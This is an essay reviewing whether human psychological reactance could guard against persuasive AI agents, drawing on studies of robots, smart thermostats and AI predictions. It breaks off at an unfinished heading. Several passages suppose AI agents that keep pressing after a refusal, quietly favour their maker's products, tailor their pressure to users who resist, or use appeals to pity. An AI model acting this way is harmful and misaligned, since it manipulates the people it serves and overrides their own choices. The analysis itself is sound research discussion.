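# Human reactance against agentic AI: a dependable safeguard or a fading one?

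## Reactance, perceived agency and what a safeguard would have to do

Psychological reactance is the unpleasant urge people have to restore a freedom they feel someone is threatening or taking away. The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966, partly to explain why children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents ask and why propaganda so often fails. Much of the research since then has dealt with health campaigns, advertising and psychotherapy. Some AI systems now act on people's behalf and ask things of them along the way. In some experiments, people show more reactance when a request seems to come from an artificial agent than when it comes as plain text. People might therefore resist an AI system that pressures them, even without training or warning, but it is much less clear whether anyone should count on this.

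Suppose an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps with little direction, manages a woman's email and calendar. Her dentist's appointment on Wednesday overlaps with a meeting, and the agent sends her a message: "You must move the dentist to Friday. Approve the change now." She was already half inclined to move it. If she taps "approve", she complies, even if she dislikes the request or disagrees with it. If she closes the message and leaves the appointment on Wednesday, she declines. She might also ring the dentist to confirm Wednesday and lock the slot in her calendar, although an hour earlier she would have given it up. Psychologists call this movement towards the opposite of a request a boomerang effect. Telling it apart from a plain refusal requires a baseline, which is what she would have done if no message had come.

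### From a freedom to its restoration

Brehm's account has four steps: a freedom, a threat to it, arousal, and an attempt to get the freedom back. A freedom here is something a person believes they can do, think or feel. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for it: the person must know of the freedom and must feel able to use it. These conditions limit what reactance could protect. If the dentist has thirty free slots and the agent shows the woman only one, she loses twenty-nine choices she never knew about, and the theory predicts no reactance.

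A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise, while an outright ban eliminates the freedom. Most attempts at persuasion are threats to some degree. Kindness can also be a threat, because a favour brings pressure to return it.

How much arousal follows depends first on how important the freedom is and how large the threat is. The encyclopedia article *Reactance Theory* describes a 1977 experiment in which Brehm and Weinraub showed both effects in children. They put a toy behind a high or low barrier and paired it with another toy of a similar or different kind. When the toys were similar, losing the first one hardly mattered. The children were most likely to go for the toy behind the barrier when the barrier was high and the other toy was too different to replace it.

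Implied threats to other freedoms add to reactance. When an agent dictates the time of a dentist appointment, the person may expect it to dictate dinner plans next, and so react to more than the appointment. Giving a reason, such as "the surgery is closed on Wednesday", can limit the threat to that one decision. The evidence on implied threats is thin, though. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one early study supporting the related idea that reactance grows with the share of a person's freedoms under threat, and one against it.

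People then try to restore the freedom. They can do this directly, by doing the forbidden thing or refusing the recommended one. Indirect ways include watching someone else do the forbidden thing, coming to like the threatened option more, exercising a related freedom, denying that any threat exists, and criticising whoever made it. People can do several of these and still comply with the request. For example, the woman can approve the move to Friday, complain to a colleague that her calendar agent is too controlling, and feel better.

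### How researchers measure it

For decades hardly anyone measured reactance itself. Brehm and Brehm (1981) held that reactance was a hypothetical variable that no instrument could measure directly, so researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. In *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, Reynolds-Tylus (2019) writes that this made it too easy to blame reactance when a message failed.

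James Dillard and Lijiang Shen rejected that position in 2005. They ran two experiments, one on flossing and one on students' drinking, in which people read messages that threatened their freedom strongly or weakly. Participants rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message had made them, and wrote down whatever had gone through their minds while reading. Coders split the writing into single thoughts, removed statements of feeling and irrelevant remarks, and counted the thoughts that went against the message.

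Dillard and Shen used these data to compare four accounts of what lies between the threat and the reader's attitude. It might be counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, or both so mixed that no analysis could separate their effects. The last account, the "intertwined" model, fitted best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 20 studies with 4,942 people, also favoured this model, as Reynolds-Tylus reports.

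People can get angry at a message for reasons unrelated to their freedom, such as its spelling, so researchers measure the perceived threat to freedom separately and expect it to come before reactance. On the usual four-item scale, readers report whether the message threatened their freedom to choose, tried to decide for them, tried to manipulate them, or tried to pressure them. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested this order in a web experiment with 955 people, and the two-step process of threat followed by reactance outperformed the logical alternatives.

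Brehm defined reactance as a motivation, but the scales measure feelings and objections. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, observe that the motivational part of the theory remains largely an assumption. A high score shows that someone is annoyed and unconvinced, but not that they are about to act. Physiological measures get a little closer to motivation. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, describe work in which people imagined being barred from viewing a flat they might want to rent. Their heart rates rose at once if the restriction was arbitrary, and after a delay if it came with good reasons.

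All of these instruments measure state reactance, the response to a single event. Trait reactance is a person's lasting tendency to respond that way, and researchers mostly measure it with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, whose 14 items include "I find contradicting others stimulating". Psychologists still disagree about how many things the scale measures, and some suspect that trait scales measure little more than general mood. But in a 2024 study by Soveri and colleagues, cited by Rosenberg and colleagues, a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory raised more state reactance than one calling it voluntary only among people who scored higher on the trait. A safeguard that worked this way would protect only part of the population.

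### How large the effects are

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Language that strongly threatened freedom produced more reactance than milder language (r = .20, with .21 for anger and .17 for negative thoughts). The coefficient r runs from –1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. An r of .20 means that a randomly chosen reader of the forceful version will show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the mild version about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Whether a message emphasized gains or losses made no detectable difference.

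The next link, from reactance to persuasion, is about as strong. Anger correlated with persuasion at r = –.23, and negative thoughts at r = –.18. Multiplying the two links for anger gives about –.05, a rough estimate of scale that leaves out the other effects of forceful wording. Swapping "you could" for "you must" raises reactance modestly, and the resulting loss of persuasion through anger is small.

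A second recent meta-analysis, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 people and also found results broadly in line with the theory. The results varied widely from study to study, and age, gender and the type of sample accounted for some of the variation. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the negative link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak, and that adding more threatening features to a message did not predict a stronger reaction.

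None of these correlations can establish a boomerang. A negative r means that angrier readers were persuaded less, which can be true even if every reader moved towards the message. Some of the classic evidence has a similar problem. Bensley and Wu found in 1991 that high-threat messages against alcohol led students to drink more than low-threat messages did. The literature counts this as a boomerang, but comparing two messages doesn't show how much the students would have drunk with neither. The term has also come to cover what most people would call declining. Reynolds-Tylus applies it to someone who simply refuses a flu vaccination after reading a message in favour of one.

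Clear reversals do occur. Worchel and Brehm produced one in 1970 by telling an audience outright that it could not adopt a certain position. Underage American students drank more after the legal drinking age went up. The hospital trial *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* found that a label from a highly credible source raised sales when it should have cut them, but only for card payments at the emergency department machine. Reactance was one of three proposed explanations, and people who had waited hours to see a doctor may have bought snacks for other reasons.

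Replication is also a concern. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* cites a 2020 warning by Swire-Thompson and colleagues that apparent backfires in research on correcting misinformation can come from single-question measures or from participants guessing the study's purpose. There is no good estimate of how often true boomerangs happen. They are probably uncommon and dependent on special conditions, because a request usually involves more than pressure. It also carries information, comes from a source with some standing, and concerns an issue the person did not care much about to begin with. Reactance then weakens the request's effect without reversing it.

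### Other reasons to say no

Counting refusals does not by itself measure reactance, because people can refuse for other reasons. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) treats a threat to freedom as one motive for resisting, alongside reluctance to change and concern about deception.

Distrust is the easiest to separate from reactance. If the woman ignores the message because she suspects that the agent has misread her calendar, proof that it read the calendar correctly should end her distrust. But reactance does not depend on doubt, so she may resent the message even if she is certain that the agent is right about Friday. Fransen and colleagues note that people often feel that their freedom is threatened even when a message is in their best interest.

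Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over a program's, which can persist even when the program has the better record. Someone with this preference would take the same advice, in the same words, from a human secretary. Algorithm aversion can be hard to tell apart from reactance, since reactance may also depend on who is asking. The difference is whether the person objects to the adviser or to the pressure. Algorithm aversion should appear even when the program only offers an optional suggestion, while someone without it can still resent being told that they "must" do something.

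Persuasion knowledge is what people have learned about the tactics and motives of those who try to influence them. If the agent had added that the dentist's staff would be let down, the woman might have recognised the guilt as a manipulative cue, a tactic that bypasses her reasoning, and calmly discounted it. In practice, persuasion knowledge and reactance are hard to separate. Fransen and colleagues cite work in which a warning of persuasive intent sets off reactance, which then activates knowledge of the tactic. The freedom-threat scale also mixes the two, because one of its four items is about manipulation, and a person who has only spotted a trick will score high on that item.

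The distinction matters because these kinds of resistance behave differently. Persuasion knowledge grows with age and exposure to marketing, while reactance is stronger in the young in several studies that Fransen and colleagues review. Teaching people to recognise a tactic might strengthen their persuasion knowledge without increasing their reactance.

### Perceived agency

Brehm's theory gives a reason why it should matter who or what makes a request. Some obstacles are impersonal, such as rain closing a tennis court, while others are attempts by somebody to influence a particular person. People tend to oppose a message more when they perceive a strong intent to persuade them. They attribute intent to a colleague but not to a calendar alert. An AI agent falls somewhere between the two, and how much intent people attribute to it varies a good deal from person to person.

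Perceived agency is how far a person sees a system as having aims and acting on its own, whatever the system really is. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, whose experiments Steindl and colleagues review, use the narrower idea of social agency, which is how far people perceive an agent as "capable of social behavior that resembles human-human interaction". Social cues such as faces, voices, gestures and manners contribute most directly to perceived social agency. The two perceptions can differ. A user may see a great deal of agency in a faceless program that cancels meetings on its own initiative, and none in a smiling cartoon on a ticket machine.

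Brain imaging provides a hint that reactance involves thinking about another mind. Steindl and colleagues report that, compared with situations that merely arouse anger, those that arouse reactance produced activity in regions that earlier research had linked to inferring what other people think. Those regions also have other functions, so this evidence is suggestive at most. It would fit the idea that people need to see a will behind the pressure before they resist it as pressure.

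However, more agency does not necessarily mean more reactance. Sources that seem powerful, expert or authoritative tend to look more threatening, while sources that seem similar to the reader, such as peers, can look less threatening. An agent that behaves more like a person might therefore increase a user's reactance by seeming to want something, or reduce it by seeming like a friend.

### Five tests

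To serve as a safeguard against AI systems that push people, reactance would have to occur, change behaviour, be stronger against harmful requests than harmless ones, last, and keep working when the persuader adapts. In a given case, it can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

Researchers can use the scales to test in a laboratory whether resistance arises, but who resists and when matter as much as the average. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, controlling and supportive messages did equally well. Laurin and colleagues found in 2013 that only people with mental capacity to spare reacted against a restriction, and that the others even justified it. People often turn to an AI adviser because they are unsure or short of time, so if these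 findings carry over, resistance would be weakest when people rely on the advice most.

Judging reactance as a safeguard requires measuring what people do, such as whether they press a button, send money or move an appointment. Much of the literature measures only attitudes and intentions, and people who report anger on a questionnaire may still comply, for the reasons already given. Arousing reactance may not change even their intentions. In *The reactive spiral* (2024), one group did a writing task designed to arouse reactance and another did a harmless one before both read a highly restrictive message. The groups' intentions did not differ significantly, although an auxiliary analysis found an indirect effect through anger, perceived threat and attitudes.

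The theory gives least reason to expect that people will resist harmful requests in particular. Reactance responds to a threat to choice, and none of Brehm's four steps refers to whether the advice is good. In much of the evidence, people resist sound advice to floss, use sunscreen, drink less and get vaccinated. *The reactive spiral* reports preliminary results suggesting that an earlier, unrelated threat can raise reactance to the next one, so people could resist a harmless request because of some other message. For reactance to work as a safeguard, people would have to refuse harmful requests from an AI system more often than harmless ones, by a margin that makes up for the good advice they turn down.

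Whether resistance lasts depends partly on how it began. Silvia found in 2006 that when a threat to their freedom came at the end of a message, people disagreed at once but the disagreement faded. When the threat came at the start, they argued against the message and doubted its source throughout, and their disagreement lasted. Schumpe and Leander describe an account in which reactance is lowest when restoring a freedom is either very easy or impossible, which helps to explain why people react more strongly just before a restriction takes effect than just after. Laurin and colleagues showed in 2012 that people rationalise a restriction that is certain to come and resist one that might not. Repeated failure to restore a freedom can end in something like learned helplessness, where people stop trying. These findings suggest that opposition to an AI system would be strongest while its use is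 still undecided and would weaken once people could no longer avoid it.

Finally, a dependable safeguard would have to work against a persuader that adapts. The figure of r = .20 for forceful language also measures how much a persuader can gain by softening the words. Psychotherapists already adapt to their patients. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (Beutler, Edwards and Someah, 2018) pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that less directive treatment had a large benefit for highly reactant patients (d = 0.79, or about four fifths of a standard deviation). Therapists do this for the patient's good, but an AI system that could tell which users resist instructions could make the same adjustment for any purpose.

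## Washing machine advice from a robot: does perceived agency raise reactance?

Much of the case that people resist an artificial agent more than plain text rests on an online experiment published by Roubroeks, Ham and Midden in 2011. Participants read advice on saving energy when using a washing machine. One group saw only the text, another saw it with a still picture of a robot, and another saw it with a short film clip of the same robot. Some versions used more controlling language than others. The researchers measured reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts, as Dillard and Shen had proposed.

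People who saw the picture or the film reported more reactance than people who saw text alone. Controlling language also raised reactance, as it does in health messages. Later work, including *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, builds on the result.

The result for the still picture is odd, because Roubroeks and colleagues expected reactance to rise with the social agency of the messenger, and a picture has very little. It can't speak, move or notice whether anyone takes its advice. Midden (2013), in *Using Persuasive Technology to promote sustainable behavior*, describes an experiment that may explain this result. People received feedback on their energy use either from a computer or from the iCat, a robot with a cat's face, and the feedback came as speech or as coloured light. A face or a voice was enough to make people save energy, and having both added nothing. Midden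 thinks a single cue sets off a social script, after which more realism makes no difference. If reactance works the same way, a film would raise it no more than a still picture does.

But the iCat experiment measured energy saved, so its social cues made people cooperate. In another experiment that Midden describes, people who got social feedback from an artificial agent used 47% less energy than people who got only facts. Researchers at one university had therefore found that a robot makes advice more annoying and feedback more effective. Both can be true because a person can be annoyed and still comply. So the extra reactance a robot provokes may be smaller than the extra influence it brings.

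### A robot with a different goal

Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010) had already tried something closer to agency than a picture. In *The Dominant Robot*, they had people program a washing machine while a robot gave them advice in more or less threatening terms. They also varied whether the robot's goal matched the participant's. For example, the robot's goal might be to save electricity while the participant wanted clean shirts.

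The more threatening advice produced more reactance. Participants who got threatening advice from a robot with a conflicting goal were the angriest. Threatening advice also made participants try harder to restore their freedom, and reactance explained part of that effect.

The 2010 experiment bears more directly on AI agents than the better-known one from 2011, because a stated goal changes what people think the messenger is after, while a picture changes what it looks like. But someone who wants clean shirts could reasonably be annoyed by an adviser who is trying to save electricity simply because they disagree with that goal. The experiment can't fully separate this disagreement from reactance, and the extra effect of the conflicting goal appeared on a measure of anger, which disagreement can also raise.

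Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) found something similar without a robot. In four studies, consumers received recommendations from experts and from "intelligent agents". When the advice was unsolicited and contradicted a person's first impression, it caused reactance and a behavioral backlash. A conflict between the advice and the person's existing preference seems to be enough to cause reactance.

### The SociBot experiments

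Aimi Ghazali, working with Ham and others at Eindhoven, studied the question in laboratory experiments. Several used SociBot, a robot with a torso and a human-like head with a projected animated face. Participants played a decision game while the experimenters used the robot or a text to try to influence their choices.

The results began to conflict almost at once. In 2017 Ghazali and colleagues reported that social cues reduced reactance to a rude robot, the reverse of what the laundry experiment would suggest. *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise, Sociability* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2017) compared text, a robot with elementary social cues and a robot with advanced ones, each using high or low controlling language. Players picked the most social robot as the most expert adviser and the text as the most trusted. Agents that used less controlling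 language also seemed more human. This is a problem for the whole series, because if gentler wording makes a robot seem more human, an experimenter can't vary wording and human likeness independently.

A year later the group reported the opposite pattern. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) compared an artificial agent that was not a robot with two versions of a social robot. The minimal version had a human-like face, spoke and blinked. The enhanced version also moved its head, changed its expression and put emotion into its voice. Participants showed more reactance when the agent had more social cues, and the effect was stronger in people who felt involved in the task.

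*Poker Face Influence* (2018) reports a very similar comparison between persuasive text, SociBot with minimal cues and SociBot with enhanced cues. In this study, the robot with minimal cues provoked less reactance than either the text or the robot with enhanced cues. The set-ups are so alike that the two papers may not be independent evidence.

In 2019 Ghazali and colleagues moved from studying the number of cues to studying how well the robot responded to the person. A robot that copied the participant's head movements and gave praise at suitable moments provoked less reactance than less responsive robots. People also liked it more, but they did not comply with it more.

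| Experiment | What people did | What varied | Where reactance was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roubroeks and colleagues, 2011 | Read advice online | Text, picture or film of a robot | With a picture or film |
| Ghazali and colleagues, 2017 (rude robot) | Played a game | Social cues and wording | With fewer cues, when the robot was rude |
| *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* | Took part in a laboratory task | Non-robotic agent, minimal robot, enhanced robot | With more cues, above all in involved users |
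| *Poker Face Influence* | Played a game | Text, minimal robot, enhanced robot | With text and with the enhanced robot |
| Ghazali and colleagues, 2019 | Dealt with a persuasive robot | How well the robot responded | With less responsive robots |

### A frown and a smile

The most informative experiment in the series changed the robot's face but kept its words the same. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018) asked 72 adults (average age 24) to mix a drink for an alien. The game had ten choices, each with one right answer. Players started with 20 credits. They spent one credit to make a choice themselves or two to let the robot make it, and won four for a right answer. For half the players, the robot had upturned eyebrows and lips, which people tend to trust in a human face. For the other half, it had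 lowered eyebrows and a downturned mouth. Both groups heard the robot speak in commands, such as "Definitely, choose honey!"

Players who saw the robot's friendlier face averaged 1.07 on reactance, and those who saw the sterner face averaged 1.91, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. The pooled effect of forceful wording in the previous section, r = .20, is about 0.4 standard deviations. The angle of the robot's eyebrows and mouth therefore made roughly three times as much difference in this single small experiment as forceful language usually does. The true effect is probably smaller, because small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate it.

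Players' anger differed between the two faces, but their negative thoughts and their ratings of how human-like the robot was did not differ significantly. Liking statistically accounted for the whole effect of the face on reactance. Ghazali and colleagues call this full mediation, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Players reported their liking and anger after the same game, so the analysis cannot show which came first. If the robot had irritated players for half an hour, they were unlikely to rate it as warm and approachable.

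The players' behavior is harder to square with the idea that reactance is a safeguard. The robot's face affected how often players let it choose, with the friendlier robot choosing 5.3 times out of ten and the sterner one 4.3 times. But while players with higher reactance tended to report much less trust in the robot (r = –.74), their reactance had no relationship with how often they let it choose (r = –.02).

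These experiments don't reliably show whether a robot's gender affects reactance. Ghazali and colleagues conclude in their summary that people react more against a robot of the opposite gender, but the overall scores were almost identical, at 1.52 for the opposite gender and 1.47 for the same one. Only negative thoughts differed, with borderline statistical significance, and anger was slightly higher with a robot of the same gender. *Poker Face Influence*, from the same group in the same year, reports exploratory results in which people paired with a robot of the opposite gender showed less reactance.

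### Why the results disagree

*Poker Face Influence* offers the neatest way to reconcile the results of the series. If reactance falls when a plain robot replaces text and rises again when the robot becomes more expressive, then adding social cues can raise or lower it, depending on which versions an experimenter compares. This pattern would fit the 2017 experiment with the rude robot and both of the 2018 comparisons. It doesn't fit the laundry experiment, where a still picture of a robot, about as plain as a robot can be, produced more reactance than text did.

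One difference is how the robots were introduced. In the experiment on faces, at least, the experimenter told players that SociBot was on their team and was there to help them get the highest score. The robot in the washing machine picture had no such introduction. Social cues might make a robot seem more companionable if it is a teammate but more intrusive if it is a stranger. This would fit the 2010 finding on conflicting goals, although none of the experiments tested it by introducing the same robot in both ways.

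Forceful words also meant something different in the games. Ghazali and colleagues gave the robot its commanding style because their earlier experiment had found that forceful language from a robot led to more compliance and less reactance, the reverse of the usual result in health communication. But players had no prior opinion about what an alien likes to drink, so they may have heard "Definitely, choose honey!" as a confident tip. A smoker who hears "You must quit" has a habit to defend. In Brehm's theory, reactance depends on how important the freedom is, and the freedom to choose an alien's ingredients isn't very important. The stronger effect of social cues on involved users in 2018 fits this explanation.

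Liking explains more of the results than the number of cues does. The friendlier face and the responsive robot of 2019 both reduced reactance, and people liked both of them more. People may like or dislike an emotional voice and a moving head depending on how well they are made, so adding such features could lower or raise reactance. The still picture is again the result that fits least well, unless people disliked the look of that robot. Because liking can explain either a rise or a fall after the fact, testing it requires measuring liking beforehand and predicting the direction of the effect.

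Some of the disagreement may be noise. Hafizalshah (2024), in *Explication of Social Cues on Persuasive Robots for Mental Health Support*, a thesis that Ghazali and Ham helped to supervise, had 60 young Malaysians play a game about exercise. The robot used high or low controlling language, with or without praise. Neither the language nor the praise affected compliance, and participants thought well of the robot whichever version they got. But with 30 people on each side of a comparison, a researcher would detect an effect of r = .20 only about one time in three. A null result from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence against an effect, and a series of experiments that size will produce contradictory results even if the underlying effect stays the same.

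### Looking human and having aims

Almost all of these experiments varied how human the messenger seemed, which may not be the same as varying its agency. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) call the definition of social agency shared by the Roubroeks and Ghazali experiments circular, because it relies on the idea of a social agent without saying what one is. They also object to how Ghazali's group measured social agency in one experiment, by asking how "real" and how much "like a living creature" the robot was. A very capable email agent would score low on both questions.

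Jackson and Williams define an agent by behaviour that a user can observe. It interacts with its surroundings, can change what it is doing unprompted, and can adapt as a result of its interactions. A social agent must also be able to affect a person's "face", roughly their standing and their wish to be left alone. A photograph of a robot does none of this, so the 2011 result is evidence about appearance. It was treated as evidence about agency mainly because of the choice of words.

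They also point out that in one of the Ghazali group's experiments, the social cues did not significantly affect how much people felt their autonomy was threatened. In the usual account, reactance follows a perceived threat to freedom. If a cue changes people's anger without changing how threatened they feel, the anger probably has another source. Dislike of the robot is the obvious candidate, but the scale would still record that anger as reactance.

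One Eindhoven experiment varied what people were told about a robot's agency while keeping the robot the same. In *The Illusion of Agency*, Midden and Ham (2012) had people carry out tasks on a washing machine while a robot commented on their energy use, with remarks such as "Your energy consumption is too high". The researchers told some participants that a human controlled the robot's feedback, others that the robot acted on its own, and others that its feedback was random. A further group got plain facts and no robot. People used less energy with the robot than with the facts, whatever they had been told about it. They rated the random robot lowest for agency, so they had taken in what they were told.

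If agency aroused strong reactance, the human-controlled robot should have had less influence, but it didn't. This result is not decisive, because Midden and Ham measured energy use, and more agency might have increased both the robot's authority and people's annoyance, with the two effects cancelling out. A remark about consumption is also gentler than an order, so it may have provoked less reactance. Still, people who follow a robot after learning that its comments are random are not distinguishing much between good and bad advice.

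### A dog that wants the rubbish taken out

*Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (Sumi and Osawa, 2026) instead tests agents that look nothing like humans but have obvious goals. A virtual dog, cat and horse tried to get people to throw away rubbish, provide food or put down a smartphone. In one condition each animal moved like its species, and in another all three shared the same movements. In the baseline, a visible dog only barked.

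The expressive animals did better than the barking dog in several tasks, both at making their intentions clear and at getting people to act. Realistic movement had no consistent advantage over shared movement. Reactance and discomfort stayed low in every condition.

The experiment varied how easily people could read an agent's aim, and they readily acted on it when they could. So seeming to want something does not by itself provoke much resistance. The animals, however, had no way to give orders. Sumi and Osawa explain that such agents work by appearing sad, in need or vulnerable, and that the person works out what the animal wants and chooses to help. Brehm's theory predicts little reactance to such an appeal, because the choice still feels like the person's own.

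The study did not include a human-like robot making the same requests or an animal that bullied people, and most people have no strong wish to keep their rubbish. The low reactance scores might therefore be due as much to the tasks as to the animals. Still, a persuader would want this combination of low reactance and changed behaviour. An appeal to pity can steer people at least as well as a command, and people watching for pressure may not notice any.

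### From scripted robots to agents with goals

The laundry experiment treated text as the messenger with no social agency, and *Poker Face Influence* also compared its robots with text. That made sense at the time, but most people now deal with AI agents through text. An agent built on a language model can answer objections, remember last week's conversation and move a meeting without being asked. To its user, it appears to meet Jackson and Williams's conditions for an agent better than any robot in these experiments did. So the finding that a robot provokes more reactance than text does not establish how people will respond to text from an agent that can act.

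The robots also had no stake in the outcome. In the alien drink game, an experimenter in another room controlled the order of SociBot's advice, and the robot did not change its behaviour if a player reacted badly. Rejecting its advice affected only the score. An AI agent pursuing a goal might ask again, offer a different reason or look for a way round the refusal. Each new attempt is another threat to the person's freedom, and persistence is good evidence that the agent has a goal. Reactance to such an agent could well be stronger than any seen in the laboratory.

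There is also reason to expect weaker reactance to agents. The 2010 experiment found the most anger where goals conflicted, but people usually give an agent its task, so they start out believing that it shares their goal. When a robot and a person both need to use the same lift, as in the situations that Babel and colleagues (2024) study, the conflict is obvious. A shopping agent that quietly favours its maker's products is also in conflict with its user, but the user will have nothing to react against until they find out.

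## Thermostats, predicted gifts and lockdown orders: does reactance change what people do?

In the alien drink game, players who were more annoyed with SociBot let it choose about as often as the others, but that experiment was small. Larger studies have looked at more ordinary decisions, such as how warm to keep the house and how much money to give a stranger. They measured different things, and only some recorded what people did.

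### A colder house

For *Don't touch that dial*, researchers asked 500 Americans to imagine that their utility company had sent them a smart thermostat. Participants gave the highest and lowest temperatures they liked on a cold winter day, and chose whether the thermostat should prioritize comfort or energy saving. They then read a phone notification about a new temperature setting, answered questions about reactance, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to accept the setting.

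The researchers varied the notification in three ways. Its key word was "might", "has", "will" or "must". The new temperature was either in the middle of the participant's range or two degrees below the bottom of it. About half the participants also got a short weather report as a justification.

The researchers list social agency among the causes of reactance, but they did not vary it. Every participant saw the same picture of a humanoid character with a neutral expression. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agency affects reactance.

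Their first hypothesis was that authoritative wording would raise reactance and lower acceptance. "Must" did raise reactance. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.03 for threat to freedom, compared with 2.21 for "might", and 2.00 for anger, compared with 1.37. The three milder words did not differ significantly from one another. Wording made no detectable difference to acceptance (p = .366). The researchers still describe the hypothesis as supported, but the results support only the part about reactance.

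In line with the second hypothesis, temperature settings outside the participant's range raised reactance and lowered average acceptance from 3.67 to 3.19.

The third was that leaving out the justification would raise reactance and lower acceptance. Reactance rose, and acceptance fell from 3.56 to 3.30. The researchers call the evidence on acceptance weak because they set a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests they ran. The drop in acceptance came almost entirely from people offered a temperature they didn't want. Their acceptance averaged 2.82 without the weather report and 3.46 with it, while people offered a temperature within their range averaged about 3.7 either way.

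Angrier participants were much less likely to accept the new setting (a correlation of –.55), but "must", which made people angrier than "might", did not make them more likely to refuse. If anger had caused the refusals, the extra anger from "must" should have cut acceptance by roughly half a point, and a study of 500 people would probably have detected that. More likely, people who didn't want a colder house were both annoyed and unwilling.

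So people objected to the cold more than to the command. This is partly good news for a safeguard, since it is better for people to refuse a request because of what it would do to them than because of its wording. But the weather report closed about three quarters of the gap in acceptance between unwanted and wanted temperatures, even though it just gave the outdoor temperature, humidity and wind speed without explaining why they called for a colder house. A company that wanted customers to accept worse settings could attach a fact that merely sounds like a reason.

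Acceptance was also hypothetical. Participants answered a single question about what they would do, without experiencing a colder house. In a real home, discomfort might make people override the thermostat more often than they predicted, or they might complain but leave the setting alone because changing it takes effort.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation can also make things worse. Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, showed 328 people videos of someone using eight fictional applications, including a film recommender, a car navigation system and a thermostat. Half the participants saw versions that explained why the application had made its choices. The researchers also used an icon and a line of text to draw half the participants' attention to the presence of AI.

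Averaged over the eight applications, explanations had no significant effect on reactance (p = .72). They lowered it by about 0.36 points on a five-point scale for car navigation and raised it by about 0.26 points for home climate control. The climate control result is the opposite of what the thermostat experiment found.

Sankaran and colleagues suggest that explanations matter most when a recommendation affects what the user does next, as a driving route does. That fits the navigation result, but they also list the thermostat as an application with immediate effects, so their suggestion can't explain why the two results differed. One participant complained that the thermostat used many factors but didn't let the user apply their own preferences. Perhaps a detailed explanation makes it more obvious that the user had no say. The weather report experiment had at least let participants state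 their preferences first.

Drawing attention to the AI with an icon and text made no overall difference either, although it raised reactance to the film recommender. This was a weak test, because participants who saw the icon and text were only slightly more likely to agree that the applications used AI.

The survey is further from behaviour than the thermostat experiment. Participants rated how "the user" in the video might feel, including whether advice might induce that user to do the opposite. They were guessing at a stranger's reactance and had nothing to accept or refuse themselves.

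### Being told what you will give

A prediction pressures people less obviously than an order does. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) tested whether people would defy a prediction when real money was involved. It used the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to share with another, who has no say.

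The researchers trained a simple statistical model on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games. It used facts such as a person's age, education, income and number of siblings to predict whether they would give away at most a quarter of their money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Its predictions were right about 62% of the time.

They then gave 754 people in the United States and Britain 200 points each, worth £2. Everyone answered demographic questions and learned that an AI tool could predict their choice. One group got no prediction. A second group saw their predictions before deciding, such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points." In the third group, a "human expert" decided whether to show the prediction. Each expert was an earlier participant who used AI tools at least once a week. Two of the three experts had approved the tool and one had rejected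 it.

Gifts fell an average of 4.3 percentage points below the predicted range when people saw the prediction and 2.9 points below it when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who saw a prediction gave less overall, 31.5% of their money compared with 35.8% for those who did not. Much of this change took place inside the predicted range, so someone could give less and still match the prediction.

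It is hard to call this reactance, because a person who wants to defy a prediction can give more than predicted as well as less, and only giving less leaves them with more money. People may also have taken the prediction as permission to give less. Someone inclined to give 100 points might learn from it that 51 was still normal for a person like them. Gorny and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no significant differences between the groups in what people thought others would give or considered appropriate. That makes the permission explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

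The largest drop, at least nominally, came where the expert had rejected the tool. These people gave about 29% of their money, even though they had no prediction to defy. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they were responding to unkindness with unkindness, but the person who lost money was a stranger who had nothing to do with the expert's decision. Under Brehm's theory, they may instead have been reacting to the loss of an option they had just heard about. Where the expert had approved the tool, people behaved much like those who got their prediction directly from the AI, so this kind of human oversight made no detectable difference to how people responded to a prediction.

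The experiment measured trait reactance but not anger or threat to freedom, so it can't show whether irritation turned into action. Among people above the median on trait reactance, those who got a prediction directly from the AI ended up about 3.6 percentage points further below their predicted range than those who got none. People at or below the median showed no significant effect. This is the closest these studies come to showing a reactant temperament in decisions about real money. However, this split was exploratory, and participants filled in the trait questionnaire after the game, when the prediction might still have been bothering them.

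Even if all of this was reactance, it protected people poorly. The average person who saw a prediction kept about nine pence more. That money came from someone who had done nothing to them, and the model and its makers lost nothing.

### "You must stay at home"

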